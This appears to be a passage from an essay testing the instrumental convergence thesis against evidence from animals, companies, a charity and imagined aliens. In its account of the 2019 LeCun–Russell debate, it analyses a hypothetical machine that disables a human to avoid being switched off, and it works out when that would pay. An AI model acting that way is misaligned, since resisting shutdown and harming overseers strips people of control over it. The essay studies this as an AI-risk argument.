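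Researchers could learn more by combining both methods. Lind notes that the apes and ravens earned food for correct choices throughout the main tests, so they could keep learning, whereas the devaluation test prevents this by withholding the reward. Experimenters could teach ravens that a token can be traded for one particular food, make that food unattractive elsewhere, and then offer the token again. Under Lind's rule, the token would keep its value, and the bird would keep saving it, until the bird had traded it for the unattractive food. A raven that saved tokens to get the food should stop saving them without having to make that trade first.

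One raven came close to such a test by accident. On the ninth trial she found a way to open the box without the stone. Kabadayi and Osvath's figures imply that she took and used the stone on all of the first eight trials, but took it on only three of the last six. We would expect this if the stone was only a means for her, but six trials with one bird can't establish that it was.

Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, concludes that the jay, ape and raven results contradict the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, but his short discussion of planning doesn't address the associative explanations or the failures with Eurasian and Canada jays. Given those explanations and failures, the experiments show that some birds and apes prepare flexibly for the future, but not that any of them does so because it foresees a need.

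### News that changes nothing

An animal might want information as a means to something else, but information is useful as a means only if the animal can act on it. Suppose one of two covered cups holds ten drops of water and the other holds two. A monkey that picks blindly gets six drops on average, while one that first learns which cup is which gets ten, so the information is worth four drops. If the monkey is instead given one of the cups at random, it gets six drops on average with or without the information, which is then worth nothing as a means.

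Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka reported in 2009 that macaques want to know in advance how big a reward will be, even when they can't change it. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a version of the experiment in which a monkey chose one of three coloured targets by looking at it, and then received a big or a small drink of water. Its choice didn't affect the size of the drink. After one target, a shape always revealed which drink was coming. After another it did so half the time, and after the third it never did. The monkeys strongly preferred the target that always gave this information to the one that sometimes did, and preferred that one to the target that never did.

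Tarsney points out that an agent can always ignore free information, which explains why the monkeys would not avoid the news. But a monkey that cared only about water should have had no preference among the targets. The savouring paper proposes that looking forward to a drink is itself pleasant, and that the surprise of good news makes it more pleasant. The monkeys would then want the news for that feeling. Selection could also have given them a general taste for information because information is often useful, just as it gave cats a fear of dogs. On either account, the monkeys don't seek the news as a way to get more water.

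Other experiments come closer to showing that animals seek information as a means to an end. In 2001 Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of several tubes and let chimpanzees and orangutans choose a tube. The apes bent down to look inside more often when they had not seen where the food went. Unlike the preference for information in Hikosaka's monkeys, the apes' looking depended on whether they needed the information.

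### How much of Bostrom's list do animals pursue as a means?

Technology, in Bostrom's broad sense, has the best support. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) gave seven captive crows tasks in which they needed up to three tools in sequence to reach food. A crow that uses a short stick to fetch a longer one is working for an object it can't eat and can use only for the next step. Wimpenny and colleagues caution that several mental processes could produce this behaviour, including some simpler than planning.

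Tokens are the closest thing in these experiments to an all-purpose resource, but a raven could exchange its token for only one kind of reward, from one person. Apes also save tokens, but *Great apes can defer exchange* acknowledges that after so much training, the apes may have picked tokens only because of earlier rewards. To show that an animal values a resource as people value money, an experimenter would need tokens that can be exchanged for several different things. The animal should keep collecting tokens when one of these things loses its appeal, and stop when all of them do.

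Self-preservation is harder to test, because animals fear pain and predators whether or not staying alive would serve some other aim. A test would have to show that an animal takes more care of itself when it has something left to finish, and that this is not an evolved response. The redback spider's somersault changes with circumstances in roughly this way, but an inherited response to mature females would produce the same behaviour. There is also little evidence that animals seek cognitive enhancement. An ape that looks into a tube improves one decision, but this does not show that it is trying to become better at thinking.

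None of these experiments tests goal preservation. In *Waiting for a better possibility*, Eurasian jays waited between 20 and 320 seconds for their favourite food while their second favourite was available. Some animals can therefore hold out for a goal, but the jays were keeping to a present goal that nobody was trying to change. To protect a goal from change, an animal would have to foresee wanting something different later, which is close to the ability that animals lack according to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

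If Correia's jays did have that ability, they used it to provide for a later appetite that differed from their current one. This hardly counts against goal preservation, since a passing appetite is not a final goal in Bostrom's sense, and people also buy food for meals they are not yet hungry for. A better test would be whether an animal avoids something because it has learned that the thing will take away one of its desires. Lithium chloride takes away a rat's desire for a food, but a rat that learned to avoid the drug might only be avoiding the nausea it causes.

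## Do more intelligent animals seek more power?

Experiments on individual animals have produced little evidence that they pursue safety or resources as a means to something else. Comparing species is another way to look for instrumental convergence. If intelligence leads agents to seek power, cleverer animals should generally seek more of it. In 2019 a neuroscientist and an AI researcher argued that cleverer animals don't, citing orangutans as an example.

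### The 2019 debate

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, intelligence is only a means to a goal and no more creates that drive than horns do. The two seem linked because our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain rank, which helped them reproduce. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, they argued, so they had no need of a survival instinct.

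Zador and LeCun suggested that if we had evolved from orangutans or elephants, we might be less inclined to link intelligence with dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. They acknowledged that males of both species fight over females, and concluded that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

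LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a toy Markov decision process in which a machine is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the machine off before it gets the coffee, but the machine can press a button that switches off the human. However small the risk that the human will switch it off, the machine's best policy includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

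A little algebra shows what the others were disputing. Let the coffee be worth 1, and let *p* be the chance that the human switches the machine off. Leaving the button alone is then worth 1 − *p*. Pressing it is worth 1 in Russell's example, so the machine presses it whenever *p* is above zero. Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. LeCun objected that any sensible designer would include safeguards in the machine's objective. If *r* is the chance that retaliation prevents the delivery, and *h* is a penalty for harming the human, the machine presses the button only when

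*p* > *r* + *h*

If the risk of being switched off is 1% and the risk of retaliation is 5%, the machine leaves the button alone even without a safeguard. Retaliation might pose little risk to a more capable machine, and whether it attacks would then depend on *h*. A penalty of 1 or more always prevents the attack, because *p* cannot be greater than 1.

Russell doubted that designers could anticipate every harm that needs a penalty. He pointed out that Facebook had given its platform the wrong objective, maximising clicks, and later had to replace it. LeCun took this as evidence that people correct bad objectives once they see the effects.

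Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, said the disagreement was about whether people can deal with the gap between what they want and what they tell machines to pursue. He suggested that Zador and LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. Bengio also worried that one careless or greedy person could release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build safe ones. As people, companies and machines gain power, their mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react.

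Turner, who was working on the power-seeking theorems at the time, later complained that the participants never agreed on an environment to represent the real world, or on what goals the machine might have. Without these, nobody could estimate how likely seeking power was to be the machine's best option. In Russell's toy world, *r* and *h* were zero. Zador's objection raised *r*, and LeCun's raised *h*. Turner also noticed a logical gap in the article, because even if evolution always produces a survival instinct, something that did not evolve could acquire one another way.

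### Are sub-goals weaker than instincts?

During the debate LeCun claimed that instrumental sub-goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. If they didn't, he argued, non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate. He also pointed out that the machine has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee.

He is right that the machine has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee, unlike a neutered cat, which still runs from dogs. But until the goal is achieved, a sub-goal can be as strong as the goal behind it. A father might sell his house to pay for his daughter's operation, even though he wants the money only as a means. The coffee machine would give up very little of the coffee's value to avoid a 1% risk of being switched off, and almost all of it to avoid certain shutdown. If its goal were to keep an office supplied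 with coffee indefinitely, it would always have a reason to stay switched on.

The orangutan argument assumes that orangutans don't dominate each other and that they would gain a lot if they did. LeCun put the first point more strongly in a 2023 interview with The Hub, saying that orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody.

### Rivalry among orangutans

Adult male orangutans are either flanged or unflanged. Flanged males have large cheek pads and a throat sac for making long calls, and can be twice the size of unflanged males, which have neither. According to Scott, Banes and colleagues (2024), in *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population*, flanged males either avoid each other or fight and wound each other. They also displace unflanged males from the company of females. At the study site in Borneo, an unflanged male lost his place beside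 a female in 60% of encounters with a second male. A flanged male lost his place in 10%, and only to other flanged males. Some of these displacements involved no aggression.

*Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males* reports that flanged males consistently displace unflanged ones in every population studied. According to *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans*, a lower-ranking flanged male on Sumatra who calls for females risks attracting the local dominant male, who is likely to chase him away.

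Male orangutans also use force against females. Early researchers attributed this to unflanged males, but Kralick (2026), in *No More Sneaking Around*, reviews evidence that both flanged and unflanged males mate with and without force. In John Mitani's 1985 study, small males used force in 144 of their 151 matings and large males in 13 of their 28. *The cost of associating with males for Bornean and Sumatran female orangutans* also notes that unflanged males reportedly coerce females more often in most populations. So low rank among males does not stop an orangutan from using force against females.

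Male orangutans dominate one another, but they seldom have the opportunity. Scott and colleagues watched flanged males for 3,434 hours and saw only six interactions between them. All six were consistent with a single rank order, but they were too few to establish a full hierarchy.

A male orangutan may be able to dominate more where people put out food. At two sites with feeding stations, the most successful male fathered about 57% of the infants with known fathers, compared with about 33% at two wild sites on the same island. Scott and colleagues suggest that the food draws females together, making it easier for one male to monopolise them. The evidence is thin, because each site had only 6 to 14 infants with known fathers, and researchers at one of the feeding sites had sampled only one flanged male.

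Rank is of little use to an orangutan that spends most of its time alone. Even a perfectly rational orangutan might not pursue it, so the rarity of contests for rank doesn't show that sub-goals are weak.

### Hierarchies among hens and macaques

Dominance does not require much intelligence, since it is common well beyond apes and a few other animals. The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who began recording which hens pecked which when he was ten, published his description of the pecking order in 1922. In *The centennial of the pecking order*, Strauss, Curley and colleagues (2022) conclude that nearly all animal societies have some kind of dominance hierarchy. Facial markings help predict rank in paper wasps. In other animals, rank can depend on size, hormones, the mother's rank or luck, and winning one fight makes an animal more likely to win the next.

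Maintaining a hierarchy doesn't have to take much thought either. *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies* (2018) analysed aggression in 172 groups from 85 species and found three main patterns. In one, an animal attacks all lower-ranked members of its group equally.

The most intelligent animals in a group do not necessarily rank highest. In *Low-rank Gallus gallus domesticus chicks are better at transitive inference reasoning* (2021), Daisley, Vallortigara and Regolin ranked 44 chicks by how often they pecked others and were pecked themselves. The chicks then learned to choose shape A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. Finally, they had to choose between B and D, which they had never seen together. Among females, the lowest-ranked chicks did best and the highest-ranked did worst. Among males, the middle-ranked chicks did better than the top-ranked ones, which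 did little better than chance. Low-ranked chicks presumably have more to gain from working out which birds to avoid, but the study used only one task and a small number of birds.

Macaque species live in similar kinds of groups, but some are despotic and others tolerant. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* compared despotic rhesus macaques with tolerant Barbary macaques and found them equally good at following another individual's gaze, inferring what it knew and interpreting its actions in terms of goals. Tolerant species may even have more self-control, judging by the title of *Tolerant macaque species are less impulsive and reactive*.

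Researchers disagree about whether despotic or tolerant societies should produce more intelligent animals. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes one theory in which animals in despotic groups need deception and restraint to get around higher-ranking ones. In a rival theory, tolerant groups demand more of their members because their relationships are more varied. Both theories treat the social environment as a cause of intelligence, so even if despotic species turned out to be more intelligent, their hierarchies might be the reason.

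### Why do chimpanzees and bonobos differ?

Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest relatives, yet chimpanzee males dominate all the females while bonobo females often outrank males. Chimpanzees also kill members of their own and other groups, but nobody has reported bonobos doing this. The usual explanation is that chimpanzees find food in irregular patches, which encourages competition, while bonobos have a more abundant and even supply that lets females stay together and support each other.

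But the popular contrast between warlike chimpanzees and peaceful bonobos is too simple. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) found no overall difference in how often the two species were aggressive in 22 zoo groups. Female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did, and male chimpanzees were more aggressive than female chimpanzees. Field studies of males conflict. One found more physical aggression among chimpanzees than among bonobos, while another found about three times as much aggression among bonobos, even when it counted only physical attacks.

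Zoo keepers feed both chimpanzees and bonobos, so present differences in food supply can't easily explain why the sexes behave differently in zoos. Past differences might, if they led each species to evolve its own tendencies. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* notes that male aggression also varies among chimpanzee communities, which fits the idea that feeding conditions have an immediate effect, but the paper calls for formal tests.

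Female power also varies widely among bonobo communities. Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, compiled 1,786 conflicts between males and females in six wild communities. Females won 61% on average, but the figure for a single community and year ranged from 18% to 100%. Females had more power in communities where they more often joined forces against others, and males were the targets of 85% of these coalitions. The proportion of males in the community made no detectable difference, nor did the number of females that appeared fertile at the same time. The association doesn't prove that coalitions cause female power, since females might form them more readily where they already have more power. But a species-wide level of intelligence cannot explain such large differences within one species.

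Testosterone does not explain the contrast between the species well either. *Plasma Testosterone and Androstenedione Levels Follow the Same Sex-Specific Patterns* found the same sex-specific patterns in chimpanzees and bonobos, although female rank differs greatly between the two species. Hormones may still affect which individuals compete, as Zador and LeCun suggested.

### What predicts dominance across species?

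The largest of these comparisons, *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025), uses studies of 121 primate species to compare how often males and females win conflicts with each other. Females won an average of 92% of these contests in species that live in pairs, 82% in solitary species and 18% in species that live in groups. Solitary primates evidently have contests with predictable winners, although LeCun associated dominance with social species.

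Physical differences between the sexes also mattered. Where males and females had similar bodies and canine teeth, females won a median of 84% of contests. Males usually dominated where they were more than 50% heavier. In *Evolutionary Patterns of Intersexual Power*, a study of 79 species, Lewis, Kirk and Gosselin-Ildari (2023) similarly found that males had more power where they were larger, and also where groups contained more females per male.

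The evidence on food is mixed. Huchard and colleagues expected females to dominate more in dry, cold or unpredictable climates, where food is probably scarcer, but found no clear relationship. In group-living species, females dominated more often in stable groups, where they regularly compete for resources, than in groups that split up and re-form. Splitting up may weaken hierarchies in general. *Strategies of protected area use by Asian elephants* reports that splitting up makes dominance harder to enforce among elephants, perhaps because an animal can leave.

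Huchard and colleagues tested five explanations, none of which concerned cognition, so their study can't rule out an effect of intelligence. It also measured which sex wins, not how strongly animals want to dominate. Strauss and colleagues warn that missing observations distort many measures of hierarchy, making species hard to compare. Group structure and physical strength have better support as predictors of dominance than intelligence does, partly because researchers have tested them more.

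### Power without rank

Even a perfect measure of dominance would not settle whether intelligent animals seek power, because an animal can increase the range of outcomes it can bring about without gaining rank over others. A hen's rank exists only in relation to other hens. A North American red squirrel, however, lives alone and has no rank in a group. It defends a store of cones against other squirrels, and would be better off with no rivals to chase away. A beaver that dams a stream controls the depth of the water around its lodge without making any other animal submit.

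Some animals influence others without force. Lewis and colleagues call power based on force "dominance" and power based on something closer to economic advantage "leverage". An animal has leverage when it controls something that others want and cannot simply take. Surbeck and colleagues cite earlier work in which a female bonobo was more likely to win a conflict with a male when her sexual swelling was at its largest, a sign that she may be fertile.

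Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek power in the broad sense, but that they will seek dominance only where it is a good way to get power. Russell's machine does not try to outrank the human, and would leave him alone if he could not reach the switch. So an animal that never sought rank could still be an example of the thesis. A squirrel guarding cones is only weak evidence for the thesis, because it may have inherited the urge to guard them.

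### Pinker and the gorillas

The psychologist Steven Pinker made an argument similar to Zador and LeCun's a year earlier, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He argues that being smart is different from wanting something, so a superintelligent machine would not necessarily treat us as we have treated less intelligent animals. In his view, humans combine intelligence with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection is competitive, but a designed mind need not have either desire. It could resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

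Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, since it is close to his orthogonality thesis. But even a shmoo has a reason to stay alive until it reaches the barbecue, because it can't feed anyone if it dies on the way. Pinker's argument counts against the idea that intelligence brings a desire for conquest, but it leaves open whether a machine would seek control as a means to something else. He replies that nobody clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. Like LeCun's safeguards, this is a claim about designers, and it is little evidence of what an intelligent agent has reason to do.

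Russell has his own comparison with animals, which he calls the gorilla problem. Humans and gorillas descend from a common ancestor, and the survival of gorillas now depends largely on what humans decide, even though most gorillas have never threatened anyone's plans and most people have nothing against them. Max Tegmark, a physicist who argued against LeCun in a public debate in 2023, told The Hub that when humans have driven species extinct, it has usually been a by-product of something else, as when people cut down a rainforest to make money and the animals there died out.

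The example answers part of Pinker's argument, because a logger can destroy a gorilla's home without wanting to dominate gorillas. It also shows how much depends on what the more capable species wants. Some people clear the forests where gorillas live and others spend their careers protecting gorillas from poachers, though both groups have much the same intelligence and the same power over the animals.

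The comparison is good evidence that a more capable species can end up deciding another's fate, even without meaning to, but poor evidence that intelligence alone makes such a species want more resources. The logger's desire for money may be purely instrumental, or it may come partly from the evolved taste for amassing things that Pinker describes. To tell which, we would need to see a species with a very different evolutionary history in the position humans now occupy.

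## Do companies and extraterrestrials fit the pattern?

Companies, charities and states are agents that are neither animals nor machines. They own property, make plans and can outlast everyone who works for them. Omohundro counted corporations among the agents that show the drives he described. Organisations also leave minutes, letters and court records that explain their actions. There is no evidence about extraterrestrials, so claims about their sub-goals depend on arguments about what any evolved mind must be like.

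### Is a company an agent?

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that people who worry about intelligent machines overlook corporations, which are artificial agents they already deal with. A leading AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A corporation does both, and it also has goals, makes plans and spends resources to carry them out. Some of its knowledge is in documents and databases, but most is in its employees' minds and skills. When an employee proposes a decision, others check it against the company's priorities before anyone acts.

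One objection is that these goals belong to the people in the company. The organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March wrote in 1963 that only individuals have goals, not groups of them. List (2021) explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that, on this view, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for a statement about Microsoft's managers, directors or shareholders.

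Kuipers argues that Apple and its founder, Steve Jobs, can't have been the same agent, because Apple fired him in 1985. This shows that Apple was not Jobs, but the people who pushed him out may have been acting on their own goals. List argues more convincingly that we have a provisional reason to believe something is an agent if we can't explain what it does without treating it as one. Economists explain firms by treating each as a single rational actor, and a profit-maximising firm may fit that model better than any human being. The argument doesn't apply to every crowd, since treating the pedestrians in a street as a single agent would explain nothing.

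A group can even make a decision that most of its members oppose. Suppose three directors agree that their company should buy a factory only if the price is fair and demand will last. One believes both conditions hold, another believes only that the price is fair, and the third believes only that demand will last. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one, and the company buys the factory although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit drew on puzzles like this in an earlier theory of group agents. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts their theory with an evolutionary account of how individuals coordinate their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist.

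Even if List is right, companies are an impure test of instrumental convergence. As Kuipers points out, a company probably feels no fear, so its own fear can't explain why it protects itself. But its employees fear losing their jobs, and a test on non-human minds was supposed to exclude evolved motives like theirs.

### Takeovers and the purpose of a company

In a takeover, a company's goal can conflict with its managers' goals. Suppose a company's shares are worth $10 million if it stays independent, and a rival offers $14 million for all of them. If the company's final goal is to make money for its shareholders, it should accept, even though it will stop existing as a separate business. The managers may prefer to refuse because the new owner might dismiss them.

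US courts have dealt with this conflict. Kuipers describes a 1985 Delaware decision that required a board resisting a takeover to show that the bid was a real threat and that its response was reasonable. A year later the same court held that once a sale is inevitable, the board's job is to get the highest price. The law therefore treats a company's survival as a sub-goal, which directors must give up when selling serves the shareholders better. When directors fight off a generous offer, their resistance is better evidence of what they want than of what the company has reason to do.

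The law also protects companies' goals. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that directors may choose how to pursue profit for the stockholders, but that their discretion "does not extend to a change in the end itself". Kuipers thinks people exaggerate this rule, since boards may consider employees or the environment if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interests. He adds that a company's internal checks usually stop even a powerful founder from changing its priorities much. This looks like goal preservation, but shareholders and judges do much of it, so the company doesn't have to work out that a new goal would defeat its present one.

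### The March of Dimes after polio

A charity can complete its mission, a problem that few companies face. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to lead the fight against polio. It became known by the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. It had 3,100 local chapters, raised tens of millions of dollars in small gifts, and paid for the research that produced Jonas Salk's vaccine. Baghdady and Maddock (2008) describe what it did after that in *Marching to a Different Mission*.

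When Salk began work on the vaccine in 1951, the charity's president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car would soon be obsolete. He recruited an administrator, Melvin Glasser, to think about the charity's future. In 1954, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, Glasser had pollsters ask 2,000 people what other health problems they cared about. He then drew up 28 criteria for a new cause. The health problem had to threaten people in every region and class, for instance, because the charity depended on small gifts from many donors.

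The charity's leaders rejected old age as a cause partly because they doubted that it would interest the local chapters. They rejected mental illness because it carried too much stigma and they could not think of enough for volunteers to do. Arthritis and birth defects suited the charity better, since both could cripple children, as polio did, and a virus might turn out to cause arthritis. O'Connor and Glasser were looking for a goal that would use the means they already had, whereas Bostrom's agents start with a final goal and look for means to achieve it.

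They were still looking when the vaccine succeeded. On the day of the announcement in April 1955, O'Connor said that the charity was considering mental health, according to an interview in Columbia University's oral history collection. The matter was still open in 1957, when the sociologist David Sills published *The Volunteers*, his study of the charity. O'Connor announced the new programme in July 1958 and dropped "Infantile Paralysis" from the charity's name.

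The charity had kept itself in existence by changing its goal, which is the opposite of goal preservation. The usual argument for keeping a goal had lost most of its force by then, because polio was nearly beaten and a change of goal could do little to set that work back. Bostrom also allows that an agent may change its final goals to suit other people's preferences, and the charity depended on donors. But neither point explains why the charity should have continued. Once the vaccine was in use and the charity had paid its patients' bills, an agent that cared only about polio would have had no more reason to survive than Russell's machine has after delivering the coffee.

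One explanation is that the final goal had always been broader than polio. O'Connor said that closing an organisation with so much experience and public trust would be a disservice to the American people. If he wanted better health, ending polio was a sub-goal, and the charity dropped it on completion without changing its final goal. The other explanation is that survival had become a final goal, for the charity or for the people who ran it. The charity chose a new cause to fit its existing chapters and fundraising, which favours this second explanation, because someone who wanted only better health would have started with the most serious problem. On the other hand, O'Connor handed the arthritis programme to a reorganised rival in 1964 because he thought a single agency would do the job better.

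The change of goal was expensive. Donations exceeded $64 million in 1954, then fell for ten years. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent, and many volunteers left. Donations began to rise again only in 1965, when the charity concentrated on birth defects, and did not return to their 1954 level until the 1980s. The March of Dimes has since widened its purpose again, formally adding premature birth to its mission in 2005, according to its own history.

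Other organisations have kept their goals at the expense of their influence. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union had campaigned for the prohibition of alcohol in the United States, and it went on demanding total abstinence after Prohibition ended in 1933. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield found in the 1950s that it had held to this demand even as it lost middle-class support. Two organisations are too few to show which course is more common, and the cases people write about are not a fair sample, because a charity that achieved its aim and closed would be studied less.

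### How long do companies last?

Kuipers believes that companies have a survival drive because they evolve under Darwinian selection. The survivors concentrate on gathering and protecting wealth, which they use to influence voters when new laws threaten them. If companies differed much in this drive, those without it would disappear early, and the death rate among the rest would fall with age.

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, found no such fall among more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. Apart from a safer period just after listing, a company's chance of disappearing in a given year hardly depended on its age. About half of the companies of any age were gone ten years later. At that rate, one in a thousand would last a century. Companies that were larger at the start tended to live longer.

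Businesses become less likely to close as they age. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, 20.4% of the US workplaces that private businesses opened in the year to March 2013 closed within a year. Of those that lasted nine years, 7.7% closed in the tenth. Sherwood News (2025) reports that about a third of businesses founded since 1994 survived ten years, a fifth survived twenty and 13% survived thirty. A new business thus has about a one in three chance of surviving ten years, while one that has survived twenty has about a 65% chance of surviving another ten. The survivors may have learned something, or the weakest businesses may have closed early. Neither explanation requires a business to pursue survival as a means to another goal.

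Lifespans are also a poor measure of how hard a company tries to survive. Daepp and colleagues counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales. Of these deaths, 45% were mergers or acquisitions, and only 8% were bankruptcies or liquidations. A company that is sold early at a good price has a short lifespan by this measure, even though it achieved its purpose.

### Minsky's aliens

An intelligent species from another planet would be a much cleaner test, since none of its members would be human. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985), one of the founders of AI research, argued that we could converse with aliens that wanted to cooperate, because they would think as we do. He called his arguments very weak and said he would write as if things were clearer than they are.

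Minsky's argument from economics starts from the limits on every problem-solver's space, time and materials. He argued that a mind needs the idea of a thing to manage materials and the space they fill, and the idea of a goal to manage its time. He expected any intelligent alien to break hard problems into easier ones, remember how it solved similar problems, allocate scarce resources and plan work before filling in the details. He also expected it to be aware of itself, so that it could provide for its own welfare.

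He set coral reefs and birds' nests aside because he saw intelligence as a matter of speed. Evolution took about a trillion bird-years to discover flight, while people took hundreds of person-years. An oriole could not learn to build its nest without the inherited machinery in its brain, but a person could work out how to build one within a few years.

Minsky's list overlaps with Bostrom's less than it may seem to. He predicted that aliens would divide problems into sub-goals, but not that their sub-goals would be the same as ours. Allocating resources well is also different from acquiring more of them, since even a hermit with one sack of rice has reason to budget it. Providing for one's own welfare is closer to self-preservation, but Minsky said little in support of it. He explained why a mind that looks for causes would come to believe in a self that causes its actions, but not why it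 would want that self to last.

The argument suggests how intelligence and environment could both produce shared sub-goals. Scarcity is part of an agent's environment, but every environment has it, so whatever follows from scarcity alone should hold for any mind anywhere. But little on Bostrom's list follows from scarcity alone. Whether to hoard, for example, also depends on the drawbacks of hoarding, as the great tits showed when the sparrowhawks came back.

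### The machines that could only count

Minsky's other argument, which he called the sparseness principle, is that when simple processes produce similar things, those things tend to be identical. He based it partly on an experiment with Turing machines. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a short table of rules. Because the rules are simple, one can list every possible machine, starting with the smallest. In one common notation, the number of machines grows from 64 with one internal state to 20,736 with two and more than 16 million with three.

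With his student Daniel Bobrow, Minsky examined the first few thousand Turing machines. Some stopped at once, many erased whatever was on the tape, and most of the others soon repeated the same steps forever. The few that did something interesting all counted, by making a string of symbols one symbol longer again and again without end. Minsky concluded that any mind that develops by searching through simple processes first will find counting early, and will find other processes that do a similar job much later, if ever, because they are far more complicated.

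He added that arithmetic can't be altered slightly. Suppose someone leaves out the number 4 and says that 2 and 2 make 5. Then 5 has to be even, and every later number has to change too, until the system differs from ordinary arithmetic only in the names of the numbers. If 139 and 145 are instead treated as the same number, their difference, 6, must be zero, so 4 plus 5 is 3, and the system is useless for counting sheep.

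This is a good argument that aliens would share our arithmetic, but it covers only the smallest machines in one notation, and another notation would list them in a different order. Arithmetic was also Minsky's only example, and he only suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals behave the same way. Final goals don't seem to, since counting sand, calculating the digits of pi and making paperclips are all simple goals with very little in common. Sparseness might give aliens the same tools as us, but it gives no reason to think they would use them for similar ends or want more of the things we want.

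Minsky imagined a critic asking about aliens so advanced that we couldn't understand their concerns. He conceded that his arguments may cover only fairly early stages of mental evolution, in which beings still care about survival, communication and extending their control over the physical world. He thought that later minds might stop caring about survival and expansion, and that perhaps only their ways of accounting for space and time would remain familiar. Bostrom, who also had no advanced minds to observe, thinks nearly the opposite, that convergence becomes a better guide as agents become more intelligent.

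### What evolved aliens would want

Bostrom would not be greatly surprised to find that an extraterrestrial produced by evolution cared about food, temperature, injury, disease, predators, reproduction and its young. A member of a social species might also be loyal to its group, resent those who take without giving, and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake, and Bostrom writes that in that respect it could be much less like us than an alien would be.

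Even evolved motives may be similar only in outline. Bostrom borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noticed that old science-fiction magazines showed insect-like monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. A giant insect might well want a mate but would have no reason to want a human one. Similarly, an alien could care about food as much as we do and find nothing on Earth worth eating.

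The aliens would want food and safety for their own sake, as the neutered cat wants safety, so these shared motives would not be examples of instrumental convergence. An artificial mind with no evolved fear would be better evidence if it left a burning building so that it could finish counting sand.

### Does evolution repeat itself?

Bostrom's expectation depends on evolution working in similar ways on other planets. Biologists disagree about how far it would repeat itself even on Earth. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined restarting life from the time of the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils about 500 million years old. He thought that small accidents would send it down a different path each time, and that nothing like human intelligence was likely to reappear. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, replied in *Life's Solution* (2003)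 that there are few good ways for organisms to survive and that evolution repeatedly arrives at them. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes separately.

Biologists can run a small version of Gould's experiment with bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor and kept them apart in identical conditions. All twelve came to grow faster and have larger cells, as Conway Morris might have predicted. But only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and that took more than 30,000 generations. When Zachary Blount restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability appeared again only in samples from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier accident had apparently made it possible. Nobody knows whether the evolution of intelligence is more like that of faster growth, which happened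 in every population, or that of citrate feeding, which happened in one.

The octopus is the best sign that complex minds can evolve more than once. Its last common ancestor with humans lived around 600 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms. Octopuses learn to open jars, and divers in Indonesia have filmed some carrying coconut shell halves across the seabed to hide in later. Human intelligence has evolved only once, however, and we can't infer from our own existence that it was likely, because any species able to ask how often intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did.

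The octopus is much weaker evidence about motives. It eats, hides and avoids predators, as we do, but our worm-like common ancestor must have eaten too, and even bacteria swim towards food and away from some poisons. Humans and octopuses may therefore have inherited these motives from the same source, although their large nervous systems evolved separately. Life on another planet would not share that ancestor. The case for expecting it to seek food and avoid harm rests on the theory of natural selection, and counting similar animals on Earth adds little.

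A willingness to die for their young did evolve separately in octopuses. In many species the female guards her eggs without eating and dies at about the time they hatch. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky removed a pair of small glands near the eyes of brooding females. The females abandoned their eggs, began to eat again and lived longer. Like the salmon's hormones, the glands replace one set of goals with another at the end of life. An alien species that bred this way might care intensely about its own safety for years and then stop caring about it entirely.

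## How far are a machine's goals like an animal's?

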